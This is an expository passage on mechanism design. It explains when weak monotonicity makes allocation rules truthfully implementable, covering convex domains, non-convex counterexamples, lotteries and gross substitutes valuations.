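Weak monotonicity then extends each of these outcomes to many other types. The first type gets nothing, so anyone who values both the first unit and the two units together less than she does must also get nothing. As the three types move closer to (6, 3), the outcomes they determine fill the whole square of possible values, apart from the boundaries:

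- If the first unit is worth less than 6 and the two together less than 9, she gets nothing.
- If the first is worth more than 6 and the second less than 3, she gets one unit.
- If the second is worth more than 3 and the two together more than 9, she gets two.

These are exactly the choices of a buyer who is offered one unit for 6 or two for 9. For example, a buyer who values the first unit at 4 and the second at 7 takes both, although the first is worth less to her than the price of one unit.

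If later units can't be worth more than earlier ones, (6, 3) is still a possible type. But if the prices were 3 and 6, no type would have those marginal values, so the general proof has to use other types to find the boundaries.

#### Ties at the edge of the domain

The price formula can fail when a marginal value is at 0 or at its upper limit. Suppose again that each of two units is worth between 0 and 10. The rule gives a buyer nothing if the two together are worth less than 4 to her. Otherwise it gives her both, unless the second unit is worth 0 to her and the first is worth at least 7, in which case she gets only one.

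This rule is weakly monotone, but the formula charges 7 for either one unit or two, because the lowest first-unit value among types that get exactly one unit is 7 and the lowest second-unit value among types that get two is 0. A buyer who values two units at 5 in total would get both and pay 7.

Bikhchandani and colleagues solve this by first changing the rule at the edge of the domain. Every type that got two units and values the second at 0 now gets one. The lowest first-unit value among types with one unit is now 4, and the formula charges 4 for either one unit or two. These prices also make the original rule truthful, because the second unit is free and the types that lost it value it at 0. Similarly, the changed rule gives a unit to any type that narrowly missed it despite valuing it at the upper limit. These changes affect almost no types, and this method can repair every weakly monotone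 rule.

Some exceptions at the edge do break incentive compatibility. In an example from the supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a buyer gets nothing if she values both the first and the third of three units at 0, and gets all three otherwise. A buyer who values only the first unit gets all three however little it is worth to her, so the three units can't cost anything. A buyer who values only the second unit, at 1, gets nothing, so she would lie to get all three for free. This rule violates weak monotonicity because a buyer who values only the first unit, at 0.01, gets all three, while a buyer who values only the second, at 1, gets nothing even though the three units are worth more to her.

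#### When values depend on what others know

The result for identical units also covers some auctions in which a bidder's values depend on the others' information. Bikhchandani and colleagues (2003) assume that each bidder has a separate piece of information about each successive unit that affects only that unit's value, and that her value for a unit rises continuously with her own information about it. Once the others' information is fixed, her marginal values again vary between fixed limits, although the lower limit may now be above 0. Weak monotonicity is then enough for ex-post incentive compatibility.

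### Why a larger domain helps

It is easier to prove that weak monotonicity implies incentive compatibility when agents have more possible lies. A larger domain adds truth-telling conditions, but it also adds pairs of types at which the rule must satisfy weak monotonicity. A rule that is weakly monotone on a small domain may have no weakly monotone extension to a larger one.

The three-type example shows how this works. Add a fourth type that values $a$ at 0, $b$ at 53 and $c$ at 77. The rule has to give her something, but each of the three outcomes violates weak monotonicity:

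| Outcome for the new type | Violation |
|---|---|
| $a$ | From the new type to type 3, the outcome moves from $a$ to $c$, but $c$'s advantage over $a$ falls from 77 to 75 |
| $b$ | From type 1 to the new type, the outcome moves from $a$ to $b$, but $b$'s advantage over $a$ falls from 55 to 53 |
| $c$ | From type 2 to the new type, the outcome moves from $b$ to $c$, but $c$'s advantage over $b$ falls from 25 to 24 |

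Gui and colleagues turn this into a general method of proof. Suppose that a weakly monotone rule has a negative cycle of outcomes. They look for a type whose values satisfy

$$v(b) - v(a) \;>\; \ell(a,b)$$

for every edge from $a$ to $b$ on the cycle. Such values exist because the left sides add up to zero around the cycle, while the right sides add up to a negative number. By weak monotonicity, no type that gets $a$ can value $b$ by that much more, so the new type can't get any outcome on the cycle. If her values for all other outcomes are low enough, she can't get those either. A rule must give every type in its domain some outcome, so if the domain contains this type, the negative cycle can't exist.

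With this method, Gui and colleagues prove the theorem for any finite set of outcomes whose values can vary independently between 0 and 1. The hard part is finding a type with values in that range, especially when the rule chooses one outcome over another only for types that value the first at 1 and the second at 0, since no type can have a larger difference. In that case, they merge the two outcomes and show that the new rule is still weakly monotone and still has a negative cycle. They repeat this until they reach a rule for which they can find the type they need.

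Adding types doesn't always help, because the new types may form negative cycles of their own. The domain must contain the types that would expose a negative cycle. In the example, the fourth type lies inside the triangle whose corners are the original three, and a convex domain that contains the corners also contains everything inside. *Convex Choice* (2024) recounts Michael Saks and Lan Yu's 2005 proof that weak monotonicity is enough on any convex domain when the rule has finitely many outcomes.

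## Why weak monotonicity is enough on convex domains

A convex domain contains every weighted average of its types. If it contains a resident who values the library at 2 and the pool at 6, and another who values them at 4 and 0, it also contains a resident who values both at 3, and every other type on the line segment between the first two. Saks and Yu proved that on a convex domain, a deterministic rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable if and only if it is weakly monotone.

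Convex domains include all rich domains and many others. For example, a convex domain can have an upper limit on values. It can also consist only of bidders who value an apple and a pear together at the sum of their separate values, since averaging two such bidders' valuations gives another of the same kind. Christodoulou and colleagues note that the scheduling domain is likewise convex, because the time a machine needs for several tasks is the sum of its times for each.

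According to Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, the main geometric step of Saks and Yu's proof had already appeared in a 1999 paper by Jehiel and colleagues. The theorem relies on several premises:

- Utility is quasi-linear, unlike that of the voter in Tideman and Tullock's example.
- Each agent knows her own value for every outcome, unlike the oil companies that have surveyed the same field.
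- The rule has finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, some weakly monotone rules have no truthful payments even on a convex domain.
- The rule doesn't use lotteries. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Supplement to “Monotonicity and Implementability”*, relax this premise and allow lotteries as long as the rule uses only finitely many different ones.
- The set of value lists is convex. A type here is the list of an agent's values for all the outcomes. It is not enough that some parameter behind those values, such as the size of a firm, can take any value in an interval.

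### Moving along a line

Fix the other agents' reports and take two types, $v$ and $w$. Let the agent's type move steadily from $v$ to $w$, so that it is $v_t = (1-t)v + tw$ at time $t \in [0,1]$. Let $a_t$ be the outcome the rule picks for $v_t$.

Suppose for now that truthful prices exist. While the outcome stays the same, so does its price, and the agent's utility changes by exactly as much as her value for that outcome. When the outcome switches, she is indifferent between the old one and the new one, so her utility doesn't jump. Between $v$ and $w$, her utility therefore rises by

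$$G(v,w) \;=\; \int_0^1 \bigl[\, w(a_t) - v(a_t) \,\bigr]\, dt.$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which her value for the current outcome changes. The formula contains no prices, so we can calculate $G$ from the rule alone.

Suppose again that Ben faces prices of 0 for a library, 3 for a pool and 5 for a park, and that he always values the library at 0. The table shows three moves between his possible types.

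| Start (pool, park) | End (pool, park) | Where the outcome switches | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 6, 0 | To the pool, when he values it at 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| 6, 0 | 6, 12 | To the park, when he values it at 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| 0, 0 | 6, 12 | To the park, when he values it at 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |

The first two moves together lead to the same type as the third, and they add up to the same gain.

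If we know only that the rule is weakly monotone, we can still calculate $G$. For two times $s < t$, weak monotonicity gives

$$v_t(a_t) - v_t(a_s) \;\ge\; v_s(a_t) - v_s(a_s).$$

The type has moved by $v_t - v_s = (t-s)(w-v)$, so this rearranges to

$$w(a_t) - v(a_t) \;\ge\; w(a_s) - v(a_s).$$

The speed therefore never falls on the way from $v$ to $w$. It has the same role as the quantity in Myerson's auction. With finitely many outcomes, the speed takes finitely many values, and $G$ is the total area of finitely many rectangles. Moving from $w$ back to $v$ passes through the same types in reverse, so $G(w,v) = -G(v,w)$.

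### The proof

Ashlagi and colleagues build the agent's utility by integration in this way. The rest of the argument here uses triangles, following Archer and Kleinberg's *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces* and Berger, Müller and Naeemi's *Characterizing implementable allocation rules in multi-dimensional environments* (2014).

Start from any weakly monotone rule $f$ and pick a type $v^0$. Define the utility and payment of each type $w$ as

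$$U(w) = G(v^0, w), \qquad\quad p(w) = w(f(w)) - U(w).$$

Suppose $G$ sums to zero around every triangle of types, as in Ben's case. Then $U(w) - U(v) = G(v,w)$ for any two types $v$ and $w$, because going from $v^0$ to $w$ directly gives the same total as going through $v$.

Since the speed never falls, the integral is at least as large as the speed at the start, which is $w(f(v)) - v(f(v))$. Therefore

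$$U(w) \;\ge\; U(v) + w(f(v)) - v(f(v)) \;=\; w(f(v)) - p(v).$$

The right side is what type $w$ would get by reporting $v$. So she can't gain by lying, and the payments are truthful.

It remains to show that $G$ adds up to zero around every triangle, starting with small ones. The region of an outcome $a$ consists of the types that get $a$, together with the types on the border of that set. Each type $x$ belongs to at least one region, and may belong to several if it lies on a border. Because there are finitely many regions, those that don't contain $x$ all stay at least some positive distance away from it. For types close enough to $x$, the rule therefore picks only outcomes whose regions contain $x$.

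We can now write down prices that work close to $x$. Charge $x(a)$ for each outcome $a$, which is exactly what type $x$ thinks it is worth. Suppose a type $v$ close to $x$ gets $a$, and let $b$ be any other outcome whose region contains $x$. Some types $y$ that get $b$ are as close to $x$ as we like. By weak monotonicity,

$$y(b) - y(a) \;\ge\; v(b) - v(a).$$

As $y$ approaches $x$, this becomes $x(b) - x(a) \ge v(b) - v(a)$, or

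$$v(a) - x(a) \;\ge\; v(b) - x(b).$$

So $a$ is the best choice for $v$ at these prices. Since the prices make truthful reporting optimal near $x$, $G$ measures the change in utility there. If an agent's type moves around a small triangle near $x$ and returns to where it started, her utility is the same as before, so the total of $G$ around the triangle is zero.

We can cut a triangle of any size into triangles so small that each lies entirely within one of these neighbourhoods, because a triangle is closed and bounded. If we go around each small triangle in the same direction and add up the results, we cover each inner side twice, once in each direction, so the inner sides cancel and only the sides of the large triangle remain. Each small triangle contributes zero, so the total around the large one is also zero, which completes the proof.

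The last step needs convexity because the small triangles have to fill the large one. If the domain had a hole, the total around it might not be zero. The proof uses finiteness earlier, because infinitely many regions could accumulate at $x$ without containing it.

The result of Ashlagi and colleagues also covers any domain that becomes convex when we add the types on its border. For example, a modeller may start with a convex domain and exclude agents who are exactly indifferent between two outcomes. Adding the border types fills the gaps this leaves. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the rule by assigning each missing type an outcome that types arbitrarily close to it receive, and then check that the extended rule is still weakly monotone.

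### Where the regions meet

We can also use the regions to picture the theorem. As before, let $\delta(a,b)$ be the smallest advantage of $a$ over $b$ among the types that get $a$. Weak monotonicity means that $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,a)$ is never negative.

Suppose that the regions of $a$ and $b$ touch at a type $x$. Some types very close to $x$ get $a$, so $\delta(a,b)$ is at most $x(a) - x(b)$. Others get $b$, so $\delta(b,a)$ is at most $x(b) - x(a)$. These two limits add up to zero, so both must hold with equality, and the two price gaps cancel:

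$$\delta(a,b) = x(a) - x(b) = -\delta(b,a).$$

If the regions of three outcomes meet at $x$, then

$$\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) + \delta(c,a) = [x(a)-x(b)] + [x(b)-x(c)] + [x(c)-x(a)] = 0,$$

so the cycle through all three has length zero.

We can draw each of Ben's possible types as a point, with his value for the pool on the horizontal axis and his value for the park on the vertical axis. The library's region is the lower left corner, where he values the pool at less than 3 and the park at less than 5. A diagonal line separates the other two regions, since he gets the park instead of the pool if he values the park at least 2 more than the pool. All three regions meet at the point (3, 5), whose coordinates are the prices of the pool and the park.

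### Why the payments are unique

On a convex domain, the rule determines the truthful payments up to a constant. Under any truthful payments, the agent's utility rises by $G(v,w)$ from $v$ to $w$, and $G$ depends only on the rule. So if two sets of truthful payments charge one type the same amount, they charge every type the same amount. With several agents, the constant can depend on the others' reports, but not on the agent's own.

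If there are gaps between types, the allocation rule may not determine the difference in price between two outcomes. Suppose Ben values the pool at either 20 or 30 and the library at 0, and the rule gives him the pool if he reports 30 and the library if he reports 20. If the library is free, truthful reporting is optimal for Ben at any pool price from 20 to 30. If his value could be any number from 20 to 30, the rule would switch from the library to the pool at a particular value, and the pool's price would have to equal that value.

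Holmstrom (1979) had already proved uniqueness for the rule that maximises total value, in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*. On convex domains, and more generally on smoothly connected ones, only Groves' payments make that rule truthful. A town that wants to build the project with the largest total value can therefore adjust a resident's pivotal payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on her own report.

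Ashlagi and colleagues use uniqueness to prove Saks and Yu's theorem without triangles. They cut a convex domain in two with a plane and suppose that the rule has truthful payments on each side. On the cut, the two utility functions can differ only by a constant, so we can shift one to match the other. Any line from a type on one side to a type on the other crosses the cut, and the gains before and after the crossing add up to $G$. Since the speed never falls along the whole line, the truth-telling inequality follows as before.

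Ashlagi and colleagues then choose the cuts so that each piece is simpler than the whole. If all the regions share a type, its values serve as prices for the whole domain, and no cut is necessary. Otherwise, some group of regions shares a type, but no type they all share lies in a certain other region. They cut between the group's shared types and that other region. The rule then has one fewer outcome on one side of the cut, and the regions in the group no longer share a type on the other. Repeating this leads to pieces on which the theorem is already known.

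### Domains on which every cycle has length zero

*Dominant Strategy Implementation with a Convex Product Space of Valuations* (Cuff, Hong and colleagues, 2011) proves a stronger result for domains in which the value of each outcome can vary over its own interval, independently of the others. It also assumes that no outcome's region consists only of border types. Under these assumptions, if a rule is weakly monotone, every cycle in the graph of outcomes has length exactly zero. A rule is therefore implementable if and only if $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,a) = 0$ for every pair of outcomes.

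To see why, suppose that the sum is positive for some pair. Then there is a strip of types between the two regions who value $b$ too highly relative to $a$ to get $a$, but not highly enough to get $b$. Take a type well inside the region of $a$. Raise her value for $a$ slightly, and raise her value for $b$ by enough to move her into the strip. She can't get $a$ or $b$ now. She can't get a third outcome either, because its value hasn't changed while the value of $a$ has risen. But the rule has to give her something, so the strip can't exist. (If values have upper limits, there may be room for this only with $a$ and $b$ swapped.)

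With three outcomes, the borders must also meet at a single point. Suppose that Ben's rule still switched from the library to the pool at an advantage of 3 and from the library to the park at an advantage of 5, but from the pool to the park at 3 instead of 2. Consider a type that values the library at 0, the pool at 2.8 and the park at 5.3:

- He can't get the library, because every type that gets it values the park at most 5 more.
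- He can't get the pool, because every type that gets it values it at least 3 more than the library.
- He can't get the park, because every type that gets it values it at least 3 more than the pool, and he values it only 2.5 more.

Cuff and colleagues left open whether the values have to vary independently. Convexity alone is not enough. For example, suppose the units are identical, a buyer never values her second unit more than her first, and the first costs 3 and the second 6. Buyers who get nothing value the first unit at no more than 3, so two units are worth at most 6 to them. Buyers who get both units value each at 6 or more, so two units are worth at least 12 to them. These two regions of values never touch, and the cycle between them has length 12 − 6 = 6.

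Even so, the payments are unique. Any path from the first region to the second passes through the region of buyers who get one unit, so two units must cost exactly 3 + 6 = 9 more than none. Berger and colleagues give the general condition, which Heydenreich and her co-authors proved in 2009. Payments are unique up to a constant exactly when, for every two types, the lengths of the shortest paths in the two directions add up to zero. Here, the shortest path from nothing to two units goes through one unit and has length 9, while the direct edge has length 12.

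*The Structure of Dominant Strategy Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Edelman and Weymark, 2023) later showed that many two-edge cycles must have length zero under weaker conditions than Cuff and colleagues assumed.

### Small lies and large lies

The proof compared each type only with types close to it and then combined the results. The same approach works for a mechanism whose payments are given. Carroll (2011) proves in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* that on a convex domain, a mechanism that rules out gains from small lies also rules out gains from large ones.

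His condition is that every type $u$ has a neighbourhood such that $u$ doesn't gain by reporting any other type in it, and no other type in it gains by reporting $u$.

To show that type $v$ doesn't gain by reporting $w$, take a chain of types along the line from $v$ to $w$, close enough together that no type in the chain gains by reporting the next one or the one before. Let $x$ and $y$ be two successive types in the chain, with $x$ closer to $v$. Each likes her own outcome and payment at least as well as the other's. Along a straight line, the difference in value between two outcomes changes at a constant rate, so the preference for what $x$ gets over what $y$ gets cannot grow from $x$ to $y$, and it is at least as strong at $v$ as at $x$. Type $v$ therefore likes what $x$ gets at least as well as what $y$ gets. Applying this to each link shows that she likes her own outcome and payment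 at least as well as those of $w$.

For example, in the auction that sells a half chance for 1 and certainty for 3.5, a buyer with a value of 4.9 prefers the half chance by 0.05, and one with a value of 5.1 prefers certainty. A buyer with a value of 3 must then prefer the half chance too.

Carroll shows with an example that both parts of the condition are necessary. Suppose a mechanism without payments gives a resident whichever of two projects she values less, and gives her the pool if she is indifferent. If she values the pool 1 more than the library, she gets the library. To get the pool, she would have to report that she values it no more than the library, so a slightly different report doesn't help. Every resident has some range of small lies that don't help her, but the range shrinks to zero as she gets closer to indifference. The second part of Carroll's condition excludes this mechanism,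 because residents who only just prefer the pool would gain by reporting that they are indifferent.

His result limits what a designer can gain from monitoring. Suppose that a tax authority can detect and punish reports that are far from the truth, but not small misreports. If the domain is convex, this ability doesn't give it any additional mechanisms that produce truthful reports, because any mechanism that prevents small lies also prevents large ones. The same applies if people can think of only small lies.

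Archer and Kleinberg's result concerns rules instead of complete mechanisms. If every type in a convex domain has a neighbourhood on which some payments make the rule truthful, then some payments make it truthful on the whole domain. The payments may differ from one neighbourhood to the next. The result follows from the triangle argument and holds even with infinitely many outcomes. Its condition is stronger than Carroll's in one respect, because no type in a neighbourhood may gain by reporting any other type in it, while Carroll considers only pairs that include the type at the centre.

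Because any triangle lies in a plane, it is also enough for the rule to be implementable on every two-dimensional slice of the domain. Archer and Kleinberg draw a practical conclusion for algorithms that use different truthful rules for different types, such as one rule when a bidder's values are low and another when they are high. Under some regularity conditions, the designer needs to check only that the combined rule is weakly monotone for types close to each other. Each truthful rule already satisfies this within its own region, so only the borders between regions need checking.

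### When values are not linear in the type

Economists often describe an agent by a few parameters instead of a complete list of values. With ten items for sale, a bidder who adds up the values of the items she gets has ten parameters, while a complete list contains her values for 1,023 bundles. If the set of possible parameters is convex, the domain is convex too, because each value is a linear function of the parameters, so averaging two bidders' parameters also averages their values.

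If the values are not linear in the parameters, the domain may not be convex even though the set of parameters is. Berger and colleagues mention behavioural models of this kind, in which people judge an outcome against a reference point or dislike being disappointed. They also give an example of a weakly monotone rule that has no truthful payments although the parameter can take any value in an interval. With the parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 3, the values are:

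| Parameter | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $a$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $a$ |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | $b$ |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | $c$ |

The values change at a steady rate between these rows. The rule picks $a$ up to 1, $b$ above 1 and up to 2, and $c$ above 2.

The rule is weakly monotone. The advantage of $b$ over $a$ is at most 1 for types that get $a$ and more than 1 for types that get $b$. The advantage of $c$ over $a$ is at most 2 for types that get $a$ and exactly 2 for types that get $c$. All types that get $b$ or $c$ value $b$ and $c$ equally.

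But no prices work. Type 1.5 will pay at most 1.5 more for $b$ than for $a$, and type 3 won't pay any more for $c$ than for $b$. So $c$ can cost at most 1.5 more than $a$. Type 0 values $c$ at 2 and $a$ at nothing, so she would pretend to be type 3.

The value lists follow a path that bends at parameters 1 and 2, and the types missing from the domain are the ones that would have exposed the problem. Averaging the values of types 0.5 and 2 gives 0 for $a$, 1.25 for $b$ and 1.75 for $c$. No agent has these values. If one did, every outcome for her would violate weak monotonicity:

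| Outcome for the new type | Violation |
|---|---|
| $a$ | From the new type to type 1.1, the outcome moves from $a$ to $b$, but $b$'s advantage over $a$ falls from 1.25 to 1.1 |
| $b$ | From the new type to type 3, the outcome moves from $b$ to $c$, but $c$'s advantage over $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| $c$ | From type 0 to the new type, the outcome moves from $a$ to $c$, but $c$'s advantage over $a$ falls from 2 to 1.75 |

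Part of the theorem holds without linearity. Berger and colleagues prove that if the parameter set is convex, values are continuous in the parameters and there are finitely many outcomes, then a rule is implementable exactly when it is implementable on every line segment in the parameter set. The triangle argument still works because it needs only continuity close to each type. However, weak monotonicity no longer guarantees that truthful payments exist along a line.

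*Convex Choice* gives a condition that restores this step. Along every line segment of parameters, the difference in value between any two outcomes must either never rise or never fall. Berger and colleagues' example violates this condition, since $c$'s advantage over $a$ falls from 2 to 1 and then rises back to 2.

When the condition holds, we can rank the outcomes on each segment so that the advantage of a higher-ranked outcome over a lower-ranked one never falls as the parameter moves along the segment. Apart from ties, a weakly monotone rule must then move up the ranking, just as the quantity rises with the type under single-crossing. Suppose a buyer with parameter $\theta$ values her first unit at $\theta$ and her second at $\theta^2$, where $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 10. Her possible value lists form a curve, so the domain isn't convex. But both units become more valuable as $\theta$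 rises, so every weakly monotone rule still has truthful payments.

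## Where the domain is not convex

On a convex domain, the proof fills a triangle of types with smaller triangles. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy show what can happen when the filling is missing. Their domain consists of the three sides of a triangle, with no types inside, and the rule assigns one outcome to each side. These are the corners:

| Type | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ | Outcome |
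|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | $a$ |
| $y$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | $b$ |
| $z$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | $c$ |

The types between $x$ and $z$ get $a$, those between $x$ and $y$ get $b$, and those between $z$ and $y$ get $c$.

The rule is weakly monotone because every type that gets $b$ values it at exactly 1 more than $a$, and no type that gets $a$ values $b$ at more than 1 above $a$. The same holds for $c$ compared with $b$, and for $a$ compared with $c$.

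But no prices work. Type $x$ gets $a$ although she values $b$ 1 more, so $b$ must cost at least 1 more than $a$. It can't cost more than that, or the types on the second side would switch to $a$. So $b$ costs exactly 1 more than $a$. By the same reasoning, $c$ costs exactly 1 more than $b$, and $a$ costs exactly 1 more than $c$. Going round, $a$ would have to cost 3 more than itself. As before, let $\delta(a,b)$ be the smallest advantage of $a$ over $b$ among the types that get $a$. Then

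$$\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) + \delta(c,a) \;=\; -1-1-1 \;=\; -3.$$

If the domain included the inside of the triangle, it would contain a type that values all three outcomes at 0, and every outcome for her would violate weak monotonicity. She can't get $b$, for example, because $x$ gets $a$, and $b$'s advantage over $a$ is 1 for $x$ but only 0 for her. Comparing her with $y$ rules out $c$, and comparing her with $z$ rules out $a$.

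### The same failure without a hole

The same failure can occur in a domain without a hole. Suppose we remove the side between $z$ and $y$ but keep its two corners. The domain is now two segments that meet at $x$, and a straight line inside it connects $x$ to every other type. If $z$ still gets $c$, the rule is still weakly monotone, but the cycle still has length −3 because all three corners remain.

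The rule again determines the price differences. If $a$ is free, $b$ must cost 1 and $c$ must cost −1, so the mechanism pays the agent 1 to take $c$. At these prices, nobody gains by reporting a type close to her own. But $y$ gets $b$, which is worth 0 to her, and pays 1. If she claimed to be $z$, she would get $c$, worth 1 to her, and receive 1, so she would gain 3 by lying.

Carroll's theorem that preventing small lies also prevents large ones doesn't apply here, because the straight line from $y$ to $z$ runs outside the domain.

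### Lotteries fail on every such domain

Ashlagi and colleagues proved a converse to the convex theorem. Take a domain whose closure, the domain together with its border types, is not convex, and suppose that its types do not all lie on one line. Then some weakly monotone rule that uses finitely many lotteries is not implementable. (If the types do lie on one line, weak monotonicity is always enough, as in Myerson's auction.)

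The proof constructs such a rule. Here is the construction with convenient numbers. An agent values an apple at $p$ and a pear at $q$. The domain contains every pair $(p,q)$ except those strictly inside the triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). If we extend each side of this triangle in one direction, like the arms of a pinwheel, the extended sides divide the domain into three regions, and the rule gives each region its own lottery:

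| Types | Chance of an apple | Chance of a pear |
|---|---|---|
| $q \ge 1$ and $p + q \ge 3$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $q \ge p$ and $p + q \le 3$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| $q \le p$ and $q \le 1$ | 1/3 | 0 |

The first lottery is worth $(p+q)/3$ more than the second. This difference is at least 1 for types that get the first lottery and at most 1 for types that get the second, so weak monotonicity holds for this pair. It holds for the other two pairs by the same argument.

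Types on the border between two regions must be indifferent between the two lotteries, which determines the difference in price. The first lottery must cost 1 more than the second, because $p+q = 3$ on their border. The second and third must cost the same, because $p = q$ on their border. So the first must cost 1 more than the third. But on the border between the first and the third, $q = 1$, and the first is worth only 2/3 more than the third. If the gap shrank to a point, the three borders would meet there and the price differences would agree.

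To use this on another two-dimensional domain, Ashlagi and colleagues look for three types whose triangle contains a small disc with no types in it. Such types exist whenever the domain's closure is not convex. If there were none, the closure would contain every triangle between three types, and therefore every line segment between two, so it would be convex. They put a small triangle inside the disc and turn it so that each extended side passes through one of the three types. Those types then form a negative cycle. The domain doesn't have to surround the gap, so the argument also covers a domain made of two separate discs.

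In three or more dimensions, the domain might be the surface of a ball. Any closed path on it can shrink to a point, so an agent's gains around the path always add up to zero and there is no contradiction. Ashlagi and colleagues instead use the fact that two types with the same lottery must pay the same price, even if no path connects them. Their rule gives the same lottery to types on opposite sides of a gap. The price differences along a route around the gap then imply two different prices for that lottery.

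#### Chances that add up to less than one

The second lottery in the example gives the agent nothing with probability 2/3, and getting nothing is worth 0 to every type. Ashlagi and colleagues call a lottery's list of outcome probabilities a sub-probability vector, because the probabilities may add up to less than one.

If the rule must always pick one of the listed outcomes, their probabilities add up to one, so adding the same amount to a person's value for every outcome doesn't change her incentives. If a town must build either a library or a pool, for example, only the difference between a resident's two values matters. Each type then reduces to a single number, and weak monotonicity is enough, however irregular the set of possible value pairs is. If the town could also build nothing, the size of each value would matter too.

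Ashlagi and colleagues deal with this by subtracting each type's average value from all of its values. Types that differ only by a constant then become the same type, and each type's values add up to zero. For these reduced types, the two kinds of lottery are equivalent, because sharing any missing probability equally among the outcomes changes a lottery's value by a multiple of the average value, which is zero. Weak monotonicity is therefore enough for all rules with finitely many ordinary lotteries exactly when the reduced types lie on one line or their closure is convex.

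### Rules without lotteries

The converse does not extend to deterministic rules on every non-convex domain. *Mechanism design over discrete domains* (Mu'alem and Schapira, 2008) identifies settings with discrete values, such as integers, in which every weakly monotone algorithm has payments that make it truthful. Such a domain has gaps everywhere, but weak monotonicity may still suffice there because the rule must pick a single outcome for each type.

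Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy give conditions under which a particular deterministic rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable if it is weakly monotone. Define the region of $a$ as the set of types that value $a$ at least $\delta(a,b)$ more than $b$, for every other outcome $b$. This includes all types that get $a$, and sometimes a few others that are exactly at the limit. The conditions are:

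- The domain is connected and has no holes, in the sense that any closed path in it can shrink to a point without leaving it.
- The region of each outcome is connected.
- If the regions of $a$ and $b$ have no type in common, some chain of outcomes leads from $a$ to $b$, with each region touching the next, along which the values of $\delta$ add up to no more than $\delta(a,b)$.

The last condition, called local-to-global, means that an agent can't gain more from a large lie than from the small lies that lead up to it.

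The original triangle violates only the first condition. In the example with two sides, the region of $c$ consists of the two end points $y$ and $z$, so it is not connected. Removing $z$ and the half of $a$'s side next to it from the triangle gives a domain that violates only the local-to-global condition. The regions of $c$ and $a$ then no longer touch. The chain from $c$ to $a$ through $b$ has length 1 + 1 = 2, but $\delta(c,a)$ is still −1.

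#### How the proof works

As on a convex domain, $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,a) = 0$ if the two regions touch, and the cycle through three regions that share a type has length zero. Now take a loop of four outcomes in which each region touches the next, and suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ share a type and that $a$, $c$ and $d$ share another. Since $\delta(c,a)$ and $\delta(a,c)$ cancel, the length of the loop is

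$$\bigl[\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) + \delta(c,a)\bigr] + \bigl[\delta(a,c) + \delta(c,d) + \delta(d,a)\bigr] \;=\; 0.$$

Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy call this paving the loop with triangles. To show that it is always possible, they draw a figure that topologists call a nerve. It has a point for each outcome, a line between two points if their regions touch, and a filled triangle between three points if their regions share a type. The first two conditions ensure that the nerve has no holes, so the filled triangles can pave every loop. In the original example, the nerve has three lines but no filled triangle, because no type belongs to all three regions.

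The argument so far covers only cycles in which each region touches the next. In any other cycle, the local-to-global condition lets us replace each step between regions that don't touch with a chain of touching regions whose total length is no greater. The resulting loop has length zero, so the original cycle can't have negative length.

The conditions are easier to check if the domain contains types from which the straight line to any other type stays inside the domain. If the region of every outcome contains such a type, all three conditions hold. On a convex domain every type has this property, so the theorem of Saks and Yu follows.

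### Gross substitutes

A buyer's valuation of bundles satisfies gross substitutes if raising the prices of some items never makes her drop an item whose price has stayed the same. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced the condition in 1982 to study labour markets. Economists use it often because it guarantees that markets for indivisible goods have equilibrium prices.

The domain of all such valuations is not convex. Suppose one buyer wants an apple and also wants either a pear or a plum, but not both, while another wants a pear and also wants either an apple or a plum.

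| Bundle | First buyer | Second buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one fruit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apple and pear | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Apple and plum | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Pear and plum | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both buyers satisfy gross substitutes, but a buyer with the average valuation does not. If apples and pears cost 16 each and plums cost 13, she buys an apple and a pear, for a surplus of 8. If the price of apples rises to 18, that bundle gives her a surplus of only 6, so she buys just a plum, for a surplus of 7. She has dropped the pear although its price has not changed.

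Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that every weakly monotone deterministic rule on the domain of gross substitutes valuations is implementable. An additive valuation values each bundle at the sum of its items' values. Averaging any valuation in the domain with an additive one gives another valuation in the domain. This is because adding 3 to the value of every bundle with an apple has the same effect on demand as lowering the price of apples by 3, and the gross substitutes condition already covers all prices.

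It remains to find an additive type in the region of each bundle $S$ that the rule ever assigns. Take a buyer who values every item in $S$ at $M$ and every other item at $-M$. If $M$ is large enough, her advantage from $S$ over any other bundle $G$ is at least $\delta(S,G)$, so she belongs to the region. (If buyers can throw away items they don't want, one can use 0 instead of $-M$. A larger bundle is then worth the same to her as $S$, which is enough because no type values $S$ more than a larger bundle.)

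The result also covers some complements. For example, a buyer may treat left shoes as substitutes for each other, and right shoes too, but want left and right shoes together. Radio licences can similarly be substitutes within a region and complements between two regions. The result also allows the seller to have several units of each item.

None of this carries over to lotteries. Ashlagi and colleagues mention that their converse applies to the gross substitutes domain, so a seller who assigns bundles at random can't rely on weak monotonicity alone to ensure incentive compatibility.

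### Bundles worth their best item

If a town builds several schools, a family will probably use only the most convenient one, so it values a set of schools as much as the best school in it. These valuations satisfy gross substitutes, but the theorem above does not cover a domain that contains only them. Such a domain lacks additive types, and weak monotonicity excludes fewer rules when the domain has fewer types.

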